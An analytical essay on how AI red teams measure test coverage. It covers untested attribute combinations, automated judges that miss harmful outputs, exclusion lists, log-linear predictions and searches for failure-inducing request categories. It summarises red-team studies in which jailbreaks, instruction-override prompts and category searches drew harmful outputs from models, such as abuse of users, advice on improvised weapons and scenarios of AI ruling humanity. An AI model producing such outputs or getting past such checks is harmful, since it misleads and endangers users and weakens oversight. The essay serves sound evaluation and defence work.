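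The systems also differed, and the clustering used whole conversations, including the models' replies, so the "unable to respond" cluster looks more like one system's usual behavior than a subject STAR's planners forgot. The red-team columns count all attacks, successful or not, while the users' column counts only flagged conversations. That makes the users' column closer to a count of failures, though some conversations may have been flagged for unhelpful answers rather than harmful ones. None of this changes the main point that STAR's zero is no evidence about how its model handles requests involving software.

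### Failures that the judge missed

Once a cell has tests, its failure count depends on who or what judges the responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used classifiers, 35 used language models as judges and only 13 used human annotators, with some papers combining these methods. Twenty-three papers did not define harm.

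Wan and colleagues also tested eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, which they had attacked with an automated method for getting around safeguards. One of the researchers labeled the responses by hand and marked 48 as harmful. A widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 21 of these, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35.

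Most of the misses involved misinformation. Of the 16 harmful Llama-3 responses that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were of this kind. A single annotator's labels are open to dispute, especially on whether a silly fake news story could do any harm. Still, errors this concentrated could easily turn a whole column of a failure table into zeros.

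If three of the 60 clean tests about weapons had really produced harmful answers, a judge that misses each harmful answer independently with probability 21/48 would miss all three about 8% of the time. A judge with no category for the harm might miss them every time.

A judge's overall agreement with humans is a poor guide to how often it misses harmful responses, and those misses can leave a cell falsely empty. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were harmful responses that it called safe, so it missed 12% of the 112 harmful ones. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025) had a lower agreement rate, 90.8% of 500 samples, but missed only 3 of 186 harmful responses. Its other 43 errors were false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples,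 also found that automated judges overstate the success of attacks. False alarms inflate failure rates but cannot produce a false zero, so an overcautious judge is better for deciding whether a zero is real.

A judge's reliability also varies with the attributes that define the cells. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four languages. Disagreement most commonly arose when a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content, which the judge often passed as acceptable. For AI agents, the UK AI Security Institute reports average disagreement of about 23% and 28% for the two models it names, and judges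 were more lenient than humans in most languages. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges less reliable on financial advice than on overt harms such as violence. If the Thai row of a table has fewer failures than the English row, the judge may be part of the reason.

Human judges differ too. In STAR, raters from the targeted group reported a rule violation in 50% of their ratings of hate speech dialogues, compared with 41% for other raters. Someone outside the group may miss an indirect reference or a "positive" stereotype.

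Sometimes the judge detects a failure but the software doesn't report it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Many of the defects involved several turns, such as the agent losing track of which order the customer had just confirmed. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had no category for such problems, and the pass-or-fail check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, not to the judge's scores.

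A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects a recorded failure rate for a judge's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states it for language-model judges. Let θ be the true failure rate, q₁ the probability that the judge flags a harmful output, and q₀ the probability that it passes a harmless one. The recorded rate p is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

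$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If a judge never raises false alarms and catches 27 of every 48 harmful outputs, a recorded rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 8.9%. But if the recorded rate is 0, the correction formula gives 0 whether the judge catches nearly all harmful outputs or almost none, and it gives a negative rate if the judge does raise false alarms (q₀ below 1). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a recorded rate of zero gives no information about the true rate without independent human labels.

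Checking for missed failures therefore means having people reread some of the outputs that the judge passed in that cell. A second automated judge can help choose which ones. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the classifier Llama Guard 3 missed only 3 of the 48 harmful responses, so the eight judges combined missed at most 3. It also flagged 20 responses that the annotator considered harmless.

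Ecologists use repeated counts for the same purpose. *Testing the thermal physiology, habitat and competition hypotheses for elevational range limits*, a study of tropical songbirds, uses them to estimate how often observers miss a bird that is present. The method works less well if every observer misses the same quiet bird, and the same problem would arise with judges that have all learned to trust an opening warning.

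### Attributes that nobody recorded

The five cases are harder to apply when failures depend on something the table leaves out. Suppose all 60 direct questions about weapons were single messages, and the model gives harmful answers only after ten or more turns of conversation. The team would be correct to classify the cell in its table as tested without failure. Adding conversation length as an attribute would split that cell in two, even though the model and the data stayed the same. The cell for short conversations would still have 60 tests and no failures, but the cell for long conversations would have no tests and be a zero by design.

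*Ensuring That Fundamentals of Quantitative Microbiology Are Reflected in Microbial Diversity Analyses* (Schmidt, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with counts of microbes in water. Besides microbes that are truly absent and microbes that a sample happened to miss, the paper defines "missing zeros", which are microbes that live in the water but have no row in the table. In a simulation with a bag of Scrabble tiles, which has 27 kinds of tile, leaving out the kinds that nobody drew made the bag look less diverse than it was, and adding rows for 23 nonexistent kinds made it look more diverse. Using the correct number of rows gave the correct diversity, but nobody knows that number for real lake water.

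STAR shows that a team recording only race, or only gender, could miss differences that depend on both. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in the odds of hateful or stereotyped output between races or between genders, but adding interactions between race and gender significantly improved the fit of their model (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). The system was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. STAR's instructions did not include age, religion or disability, because more complicated combinations would have overburdened the red teamers, so there may be other interactions of this kind.

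Checking the table cannot reveal that an attribute is missing from it. If a team keeps full transcripts, then when it learns of a new kind of failure, it can label its old tests for whatever seems to cause that failure. It may then find that a cell it thought was well tested contains no relevant tests.

### Cells that are too broad

A cell can also contain prompts with very different failure rates. Suppose that 95% of a team's prompts in a cell never cause a failure, and the other 5% cause one 40% of the time. The cell's failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, and 60 independent tests would find no failures 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30% of the time. The 2% depends on the team's mix of prompts. If half of users' prompts in the cell were risky, the failure rate for users would be 20%.

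An empty cell is weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the tests resemble one another. Suppose the 60 tests are copies of one randomly chosen prompt, and that 2% of possible prompts always make the model fail while the rest never do. The team will see no failures 98% of the time, even though the failure rate is 2%. The table will show 60 tests, but the team has tried only one prompt. Schmidt and colleagues describe the same pattern in water samples, where microbes that clump together tend to give either a very large count or none.

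The multilingual exercise shows how broad a cell such as "Japanese" can be. In every language, human annotators accepted more than 60% of each model's responses overall. When prompts tried to override the model's instructions, they accepted only about 50% for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Such prompts made up 251 of the 699 in the full set, so a different mix would have changed the overall rate.

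Variation in rates can produce zeros that look structural. Blasco-Moreno and colleagues found no insect damage on 261 of the 475 plants they examined (55%). A Poisson model with one average rate for all plants, fitted without the most heavily damaged ones, predicted about 5%. A negative binomial model, which lets the rate vary from plant to plant, left no significant excess of zeros in the pooled data, so the gap between 55% and 5% is not strong evidence that insects never attack some plants. A model with extra zeros fit best only when the researchers analyzed the species separately.

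The remedy is to split a broad cell wherever there is reason to expect different failure rates and classify each part separately. Only structural zeros are sure to keep their classification after a split, because if no test can satisfy a set of labels, no test can satisfy those labels plus another. A cell that testers tried without finding a failure may contain parts that nobody tested, and even parts that cannot occur.

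## Deciding which combinations to rule out before testing

Ruling out a cell also rules out every narrower cell inside it. This saves a lot of work if the cell is impossible, but a mistake could hide failures in any of those cells.

Researchers who look for gaps in datasets, software testers, and transport planners who simulate a city's inhabitants all routinely decide which combinations to rule out. The first two groups mostly rely on expert judgement. Transport planners often call a combination impossible because a larger dataset does not contain it, which is a much weaker reason.

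### Gaps in a dataset

In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) look for groups with too few records. They describe a group by a *pattern*, which fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. With four attributes that are each 0 or 1, X1X0 is the pattern in which the second is 1, the fourth is 0 and the other two can be either.

Suppose a red team records whether a request is in Thai, uses role-play, comes after ten or more turns, and includes a file. X1X0 then means all role-plays without a file. It matches a Thai role-play early in a conversation (1100) and a late role-play in another language (0110), but not a late Thai request without role-play (1010).

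The *coverage* of a pattern is the number of records that match it. A pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below the *coverage threshold*, which the analyst chooses. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30 records for judging how well a dataset represents a group. The rule isn't a guide to what 30 harmless answers would prove.

Every narrower pattern inside an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, so a full list would repeat the same gap many times. An uncovered pattern is a *maximal uncovered pattern* if freeing any one of its fixed values brings its test count to the threshold or above. Suppose the threshold is 30, and the team has 12 role-plays without a file (X1X0), 80 role-plays in all (X1XX) and 500 tests without a file (XXX0). X1X0 is a maximal uncovered pattern because X1XX and XXX0 both have enough tests. Thai role-plays without a file (11X0) are also uncovered,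 but they don't need a separate entry because X1X0 includes them.

The earlier invented table, with its three attributes and five empty cells, has only three maximal uncovered patterns if the threshold is one test:

- translations from English, on either topic
- role-plays in Thai, on either topic
- translations about weapons, from either language

The list can be much longer. Asudeh and colleagues construct a type of dataset in which 20 records with 20 yes-or-no attributes would have 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns.

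Asudeh and colleagues want a human expert to decide which gaps matter. The expert sets up a *validation oracle*, a way to flag unrealistic combinations, such as a teenager with a graduate degree. The expert also reads the list of maximal uncovered patterns and sets aside the ones that are safe to ignore. Only the remaining patterns, which the paper calls material, affect how much new data the owner has to collect.

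In the red team's list, the expert can rule out translations from English. Translations about weapons need more care because only the cell with an English text is impossible. Ruling out the whole pattern would also remove the cell with a Thai text, which is possible.

### Constraints in software testing

Software testers cannot try every configuration of a large program either. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, cite studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and interactions of three or more caused progressively fewer. Testers therefore often aim to cover every combination of values for each small set of parameters.

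The *t-way coverage* of a set of tests is the share of all value combinations of t variables that appear in at least one test. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, gives an example with four binary variables and the four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. There are six pairs of variables, each with four possible pairs of values, which makes 24 combinations. The tests contain 19 of them, so 2-way coverage is 79%. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of variables for which all four pairs of values appear. Two of the six pairs meet this condition, so the same tests score 33%.

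A *covering array* is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage. It can be small because a single test covers one combination of values for every pair of variables. Kuhn and colleagues mention an array of 39 tests that covers all pairs of values for 360 variables with three values each.

Most real test sets are not covering arrays. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe spacecraft software with 82 variables, 75 of them binary. Engineers had used their judgement to write 7,489 tests of normal operation and various faults. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98%. This is good for tests that nobody designed for coverage. But 82 variables form 3,321 pairs, so about 600 pairs still had at least one combination missing. To fill those gaps, an engineer needs to know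 which of the missing combinations can occur on the spacecraft.

Coverage usually falls quickly as combinations get larger. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the tests that engineers at Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand covered an average of 78.6% of 2-way combinations, 57% of 3-way combinations and 13% of 6-way combinations.

Testers state what is impossible as *constraints*, which are logical rules such as "if the format is translation, the language is not English". Kuhn and colleagues' tool checks every test against the constraints and counts only the combinations they allow, called "valid" combinations, towards coverage. Testers write the constraints, so they also decide which combinations are valid.

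Ignoring constraints can do more damage than a few wasted tests. These six tests form a covering array for all pairs of values in the invented red-team table:

| Test | Topic | Language | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | English | Direct question |
| 2 | Weapons | Thai | Direct question |
| 3 | Fraud | Thai | Role-play |
| 4 | Weapons | English | Role-play |
| 5 | Fraud | English | Translation into English |
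| 6 | Weapons | Thai | Translation into English |

Nobody can run test 5. If the team drops it, the pair "fraud and translation" goes untested, because that pair is possible but appears in no other test. A program given the constraint would have put Thai in test 5, and six tests would then cover all 15 valid pairs. An automated red team might not detect the problem. A language model told to write test 5 will probably write something, and the team will then have a test on record in a cell that cannot exist.

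### How exclusions change a coverage score

Constraints remove combinations from the denominator of a coverage score, so each exclusion of an untested combination raises the score. The invented team's 180 tests cover 13 of the 16 pairs of values and 7 of the 12 full cells. The three missing pairs are the three maximal uncovered patterns listed above. If the team excludes them one after another, its scores change like this:

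| Excluded so far | Pairs covered | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 of 16 (81%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Translations from English | 13 of 15 (87%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Also role-plays in Thai | 13 of 14 (93%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Also translations about weapons | 13 of 13 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

Only the first exclusion is justified. The other two bring the team to full coverage without any new tests. A coverage score therefore means little without the list of exclusions. It would be better to publish the score both with and without the exclusions applied.

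An analyst can also take the denominator for coverage from the data, without writing any constraints. Kuhn and colleagues describe two assumptions about which combinations are relevant. One is that every relevant combination already occurs in the data, which may be reasonable for a very large dataset from a system with many physical constraints. The other is that some combinations will appear later. Their example is a simulation for self-driving vehicles that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but no snow under sunny skies. Coverage is 100% by definition if the analyst assumes the data are complete, but 50% if the analyst counts all four combinations of weather and sky.

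Sunny days with snow on the ground are common, so it is easy to see which assumption is wrong here, but it would be much harder with a dozen attributes.

### Inventing the people a survey missed

Transport planners simulate the daily trips of everyone in a region, but their surveys usually reach only 1–5% of residents. In *population synthesis*, they fit a statistical model to the survey and use it to generate the other residents. A good model fills sampling zeros, such as an uncommon kind of household that the survey missed, without generating structural zeros, such as a six-year-old car owner.

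*Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019) defines structural and sampling zeros using three sets: all conceivable combinations, those in the actual population, and those in the survey. A sampling zero is in the population but not in the survey. A structural zero is conceivable but not in the population. This definition of a structural zero is looser than a probability of exactly zero, since a possible kind of person may not currently live in Denmark, where the survey was done.

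Nobody has a full list of the population, so Garrido and colleagues used a test set in its place. They trained their models on 30,349 records from a Danish travel survey and held out 14,054 others for testing. When a model generated a combination missing from the training records, they counted it as a sampling zero if it was in the test set and as a structural zero if it was not.

Their best model overall was a Wasserstein generative adversarial network (WGAN), in which one neural network generates records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It produced about 20 structural zeros for every sampling zero in the smallest table and about 140 in the largest, which had 830 million cells. In the largest table, a model that generated values purely at random did about 1,700 times worse.

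The smallest table crosses 99 municipalities of origin with 99 municipalities of destination. Danes can travel between any two municipalities, so this table probably has no real structural zeros. Most of its "structural" zeros, which number 20 for every sampling zero, are journeys that nobody in either set of records happened to make. In the largest table, 14,054 test records can fill at most 14,054 of the 830 million cells, so nearly every new combination is counted as impossible.

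Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, criticised these definitions and used a much larger dataset to stand in for the whole population. They combined three South Korean travel surveys into 1,066,319 records with 13 attributes and trained their models on a random 5%. This sample contained only 11.7% of the combinations in the full data, though these accounted for 56.4% of the people.

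Kim and Bansal then penalised their models for generating people too unlike anyone in the sample. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, used essentially the same data but trained a small language model to describe each person in a series of sentences. In this table, a generated person is "feasible" if their combination occurs in the million records, and "population covered" is the share of the million people whose combination the model generated.

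| Method | Feasible | Population covered |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the 5% sample | 100% | 56.4% |
| Variational autoencoder (Kim and Bansal) | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| WGAN (Kim and Bansal) | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Language model (Lim and colleagues) | 95.3% | 76.0% |

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses records and generates new ones from the compressed form. Lim and colleagues also trained their own versions of the two older model types, which reached 73.6% and 81.4% feasibility.

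The language model may have done better because it had learned from ordinary text that small children do not own cars. It also generated fewer different combinations than the WGAN in the same study (120,541 compared with 263,925), so it had fewer chances to produce an infeasible one. A model that only copied the sample would get a perfect feasibility score but fill no sampling zeros.

### When "impossible" means "not in our data"

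These feasibility scores depend on how well the stand-in represents the population. Lim and colleagues explicitly assume that their million records contain few sampling zeros, but Kim and Bansal's numbers make this doubtful. The 5% sample missed about 233,000 combinations, which together describe 43.6% of the million people, or about two people per combination on average. If so many combinations occur just once or twice in a million records, there are probably many others that exist in the country but were missed by the surveys. The scores wrongly penalize a model for generating one of these.

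The 13 attributes allow about 197 million combinations, of which the surveys contain 264,005. The scoring treats the rest, more than 99.8% of the table, as impossible.

Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They describe structural zeros as logically impossible, but they count a combination as feasible only if it appears in a 2018 survey of 162,588 people, about 4% of the population of the Montreal region. They trained their models on 1% of these records, which contained 628 of the survey's 4,282 combinations. A standard WGAN reached a feasibility of 0.898, and three versions with extra terms to encourage variety reached 0.919 to 0.935. The version that found the most unseen combinations produced 6,408 different combinations, about 3,200 of which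 are not in the survey. Some of those probably describe people the survey did not reach.

The Montreal table has structural zeros, and many of them are easy to find. Its seven attributes give 27,720 cells. In the survey, 3.63% of people are aged 0–4, and exactly the same share have "children under 4 years" as their employment status and as their mobility status. The survey evidently gives these labels to everyone in the youngest age group and no one else, so by definition a child in that group can't be retired and a 40-year-old can't have "children under 4 years" as an employment status. This rule alone removes 13,200 cells and leaves 14,520.

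The survey therefore fills 15% of all cells, or 29% of those the rule allows. About 10,200 allowed cells are empty in the survey. Some of them are surely impossible for other reasons, but their absence from a 4% survey does not show which.

### Two mistakes with different costs

As in a log-linear model, a wrongly excluded cell is harder to notice than a wrongly kept one. If the hypothetical team leaves translations from English in its plan, a tester notices the contradiction within a few minutes of trying to write one and reports it.

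If the team excludes role-plays in Thai, its software stops generating them, they disappear from the list of gaps, and the coverage score rises. Every later search that uses the same list will skip them too, so the team may not learn of a problem until a user tries such a role-play.

A team should still exclude some combinations. In the Montreal table, nearly half the cells contradict a single rule, and testing each of them would be silly. But a team can put a merely unlikely combination last on the list instead of removing it. Similarly, Abbasi and colleagues guide their models with penalties because strict constraints could stop a model from finding rare but valid combinations.

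A red team can also check any exclusion list with little effort. The tool from Kuhn and colleagues counts the excluded combinations that nevertheless occur in the tests. If there are any, either the rule or a label is wrong. A red team can run the same search over its old transcripts and, if it has access to them, over real users' conversations, where one genuine example is enough to overturn an exclusion.

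### Hard cases

A teenager with a graduate degree is rare but not impossible. The mathematician Ruth Lawrence finished her doctorate at Oxford at 17. Asudeh and colleagues say only that such people are few, yet their oracle would flag the combination as unrealistic. Ruling it out may be fine when deciding which records to collect next, but it would be a mistake when testing whether an admissions system treats unusual applicants properly.

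Children with an income are a similar case. Garrido and colleagues mention the common assumption that children under 15 have none, but describe it as a way to simplify the population, not a strict impossibility. Leaving out a few child actors will not change a traffic forecast, but a red team testing a tax assistant might be especially interested in parents who hide income under a child's name.

A more basic problem with borrowing such rules for red teaming is that the attributes in a red-team dataset often describe what a prompt claims, whereas those in a travel survey describe actual people. No six-year-old owns a car, but anybody can type "I am six and I need help selling my car", and the model has to answer. Most combinations that are impossible in a population can therefore appear in a prompt. The combinations that can still be ruled out are those whose labels contradict each other and,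 perhaps, those that require input the product cannot receive.

Whether two labels contradict each other depends on how the team defines them. Translating English into English is impossible if "translation" requires two languages. If the label also covers putting Middle English or drug slang into plain modern English, the combination is possible and the team should test it.

A product's limits can change suddenly, and exclusions based on them then stop being valid. Suppose the invented team's chatbot accepts only text, and the team adds an attribute for whether a request includes an image, which doubles the table to 24 cells. As long as the product really accepts only text, the team can exclude all 12 image cells, and its tests still cover 7 of 10 possible cells. When the product starts accepting images, the same tests cover 7 of 20, so coverage falls from 70% to 35% even though the exclusion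 was correct until then.

Software constraints go out of date in the same way. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate their tool with a rule that a computer running Windows must use Internet Explorer, Firefox or Netscape. When the paper came out in 2013, Chrome had already run on Windows for years, so a tester who relied on this rule would have excluded one of the world's most popular browsers.

### What an exclusion list should record

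Each entry should give the excluded combination, the reason, the person who made the decision and the version of the system it applies to. For the invented team, two entries might look like this:

| Excluded combination | Reason | Decided by | System version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English text | The team's definition of translation requires two languages | Head of testing | Any |
| Any request with an image | The product accepts only text | Product engineer | 2.3 |

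The reason for ruling out a combination should be specific enough for someone else to dispute. "Unrealistic" is too vague, and "not in last year's data" shows only that the cell is empty. Writing the reason down also exposes combinations that should not have been ruled out, such as role-plays in Thai that the team excluded because none of its members speak the language.

The name of an entry's author matters because people have different expertise. An engineer can say whether the product accepts images but may not know how people disguise a request in Thai. A later tester who doubts an entry also needs to know whom to ask.

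The team can use the version recorded with each entry to decide when to review it. When version 2.4 starts to accept images, somebody can search the list for every entry that assumes a text-only product and return those cells to the plan as untested.

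## What can be estimated about combinations nobody tested

After a red team has excluded the impossible combinations, many possible ones are still untested. The team may want to estimate how often the model would fail on a particular one of these, or how likely the next request is to fall into any of them. Existing tests can help with both, but the first estimate needs a much stronger assumption than the second.

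### Predicting one cell from its neighbours

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of direct questions in English. The rate doubles to 0.2% for direct questions in Thai, and also for role-plays in English. Nobody has tested role-plays in Thai. If the two effects multiply, the failure rate for role-plays in Thai is 0.1% × 2 × 2 = 0.4%.

This is the prediction of a log-linear model without the highest interaction. Let r be the failure rate, with a first subscript of 1 for Thai and a second subscript of 1 for role-play. Then

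$$r_{11} = \frac{r_{10}\,r_{01}}{r_{00}} = \frac{0.2\% \times 0.2\%}{0.1\%} = 0.4\%$$

With a third yes-or-no attribute, the analyst can keep all the two-way interactions and drop only the three-way one. The prediction for the last cell then uses the other seven:

$$r_{111} = \frac{r_{110}\,r_{101}\,r_{011}\,r_{000}}{r_{100}\,r_{010}\,r_{001}}$$

For ten such attributes, the same approach needs failure rates from 1,023 other cells. An analyst can use fewer cells by dropping more interactions, but each dropped interaction adds an assumption.

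Even if the assumption is right, the prediction can be very imprecise, because it combines the errors of all the rates it uses. The logarithm of a small estimated failure rate has a variance of roughly one divided by the number of failures observed. With 10,000 tests in each of the three cells, the team would expect 10, 20 and 20 failures, and the 95% interval around the predicted 0.4% would run from about 0.17% to 0.96%. With 1,000 tests per cell, it would run from about 0.03% to 6.4%.

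The invented red-team table has far fewer tests. Its rates are also high enough that multiplying them could give more than 100%, so multiplying odds (failures divided by non-failures) is better. For fraud, the odds are 3 to 37 for direct questions in English, 6 to 19 for role-plays in English and 2 to 10 for direct questions in Thai. The predicted failure rate for role-plays in Thai is 44%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 87%. The formula gives no prediction for weapons because direct questions produced no failures in either language, which makes it zero divided by zero.

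### What the prediction assumes away

None of these intervals allows for an interaction. If role-plays in Thai failed 40% of the time, the three tested cells would look the same, and the model would still predict 0.4%. The interaction is the factor of 100 between the actual and predicted rates, and only tests in the empty cell can measure it.

This is a serious problem for red teaming because interactions are a large part of what a red team hopes to find. If failures depended only on the separate effects of language, topic and format, the team could test each attribute by itself and multiply the effects. But in the STAR results, differences between races and between genders became clear only when the analysts considered race and gender together.

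The prediction is still useful as a baseline. At a failure rate of 0.4%, a team would expect 0.4 failures in 100 independent tests and would see five or more in only about one batch in 16,000. Five failures would therefore be good evidence of an interaction. A team could also use the predictions to decide which empty cells to test first. But it would put off the cells whose attributes all look harmless separately, and any of those could contain a surprising interaction.

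### Searching for bad combinations

Testers can also use the tests themselves to search for bad combinations. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic's Fellows Program, searches for categories of requests that lead a model to break a given principle. One example is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A category fixes some attributes and leaves the others open, like a pattern in a coverage table, but nobody has to list the possible attributes beforehand.

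The researchers began with 1.4 million requests, mostly from public collections of chatbot conversations, and kept only the first message of each conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten attributes for each request. The researchers then trained one small language model to generate categories like those in the data and another to write realistic requests for a given category. They also trained a scoring model for each of 12 principles, for example that the assistant should not be racist or encourage illegal behaviour. Worse violations get higher scores, and a category's score is the average over 16 requests and the target model's responses to them.

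One search method, Category-Level RL, uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to produce high-scoring categories. The other, Query-Category Iteration, keeps the five worst responses found so far, with the requests that led to them, and asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet for five attributes that these requests share. It then tries requests with some or all of those attributes, plus some random ones, and updates its list of the worst five.

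For comparison, the researchers also drew categories at random from the original generator. Each method could send the target model 102,400 requests, enough to score 6,400 categories. These are the scores of the best category each method found for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, averaged over three runs:

| Principle the model should not break | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
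|---|---|---|---|
| No threats to humanity or support for AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No abuse of the user | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

The scores are comparable only within a row and are not failure rates. Both search methods also beat random sampling on the same four principles for three open models, and on all 12 principles for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study covers seven models, but the other three are Claude models that appear only in examples.

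In these comparisons, the search could choose requests that openly ask for bad behaviour. One of the categories that best elicited abuse had more than ten attributes, including an instruction to be rude and aggressive and a lot of Spanish profanity, so it's unsurprising that the model insulted the user. To find less obvious failures, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the lowest score to requests that ask for a violation too explicitly. With this filter they found, for example, that GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended improvised weapons when asked for a list of prison survival tools. They present these results as examples and don't compare them with random sampling, so it's unclear how much the search helps with innocent requests.

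### Are these failures interactions?

When asked in Chinese for a timeline of the next hundreds or thousands of years, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave one response in which AI became humanity's ruler in the 24th century. In a summary from March 2026, Rahn and colleagues write that a question about technological timelines is far more likely to produce such content if it is in Chinese and requests a sequential list. They explain this as an interaction between attributes. They suspect that such behaviour arises when developers train a model on separate datasets and it learns accidental associations, perhaps between a language and a style of answer.

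They give no failure rates for the separate combinations, so this may or may not be an interaction in the statistical sense. Suppose English timeline questions that didn't ask for a list produced such content 1% of the time, using Chinese tripled that rate, and asking for a list doubled it. Chinese requests for lists would then be "far more likely" to produce it, at 6%, without any interaction between language and format. Establishing an interaction would take a rate well above 6%, and the researchers would need to measure all four combinations of language and format to make that comparison.

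The researchers did test the effect of changing one attribute. Claude 3.5 Haiku often described "aggressive migrants" as a problem when asked in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. This category of request has four attributes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote five alternatives to each, and the researchers substituted them one at a time. All 20 substitutions made the claim about migrants less common.

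Each of the four attributes therefore seems to matter, but this would also be expected if they did not interact. In the first example above, replacing either Thai or the role-play would halve the predicted rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. A proper test for interaction would compare all 16 combinations of original and substituted attributes.

Another of their experiments is weak evidence against interactions between attributes. Claude Sonnet 4 often reminisced about a childhood in China when asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival. The researchers removed this category's five attributes one by one, starting with the least important, and found that the most influential attributes in the full category tended to stay influential as the others were removed. If attributes interacted strongly, their influence should depend more on which others were present. The experiment covered only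 one category, so it doesn't support a general conclusion.

A search of this kind could also miss a pure interaction. Query-Category Iteration relies on requests with some of the right attributes scoring higher than others. If a failure needs five attributes, and any four of them produce nothing unusual, the search has no higher scores to follow until a request happens to have all five. If each attribute occurs independently in a tenth of requests, that happens on average once in 100,000 random requests, or about once in the entire budget.

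### Combinations inside the model

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage using a model's internal activations instead of labels on the prompts. It runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. It keeps 64 directions and treats each as a safety concept. A prompt activates a concept if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

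Three of the six coverage measures that Wei and colleagues use concern combinations of concepts. The simplest is the share of the 2,016 possible concept pairs that at least one test prompt activates together. It resembles 2-way coverage, but of the four possible results for each pair, it counts only the one where both concepts are active. For the other two measures, Wei and colleagues sort the 100 prompts into 32 clusters by the concepts they activate. One measure is the share of clusters that the tests reach. The other is the share of clusters with at least one test near the edge, where the researchers expect unusual mixtures of concepts.

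Prompts from SorryBench, a benchmark with 44 categories of harmful requests, activated 45% of the pairs in the open model Vicuna, 48% in Llama 2 and 100% in Qwen 2.5. The threshold for activation was the same in all three models and may have been too low for Qwen, since nearly every one of its concepts also passed a threshold twice as high. The 100% therefore probably doesn't mean that the prompts tested Qwen thoroughly.

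Changes in the scores are more informative. On another benchmark, ORBench, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a basic test set, using the same number each time. This table gives the average increase over the three models:

| Prompts added | Three composition measures | Older measures based on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 19.7% | 12.9% |
| Other harmful prompts | 12.2% | 7.9% |
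| Rewordings of existing prompts | 5.9% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.1% | 43.3% |

The composition measures are useful for choosing tests because they rise most for the prompts a red team would want, whereas the older measures rise mostly for harmless ones. In a pool of SorryBench prompts where 70% of the attacks had failed, selecting half the batches by the composition measures found an average of 115 successful attacks, compared with 89 for the neuron measures.

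A pair that no prompt activated is much harder to interpret. Perhaps no prompt can activate both concepts, in which case the pair is a structural zero and should not count against the tests. The concepts also have no names, so a tester can't tell what to write to fill the gap. Even a perfect list of gaps would not include the model's failure rate in any of them.

### How much probability is unseen

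A team can say more about the unseen combinations as a group than about any one of them. Their total probability, called the *missing mass*, is the chance that the next request has a combination that has not appeared before.

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked how many new species he might find on another trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes this question from two similar ones: how many species exist in total, and how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species. That probability is called the missing mass.

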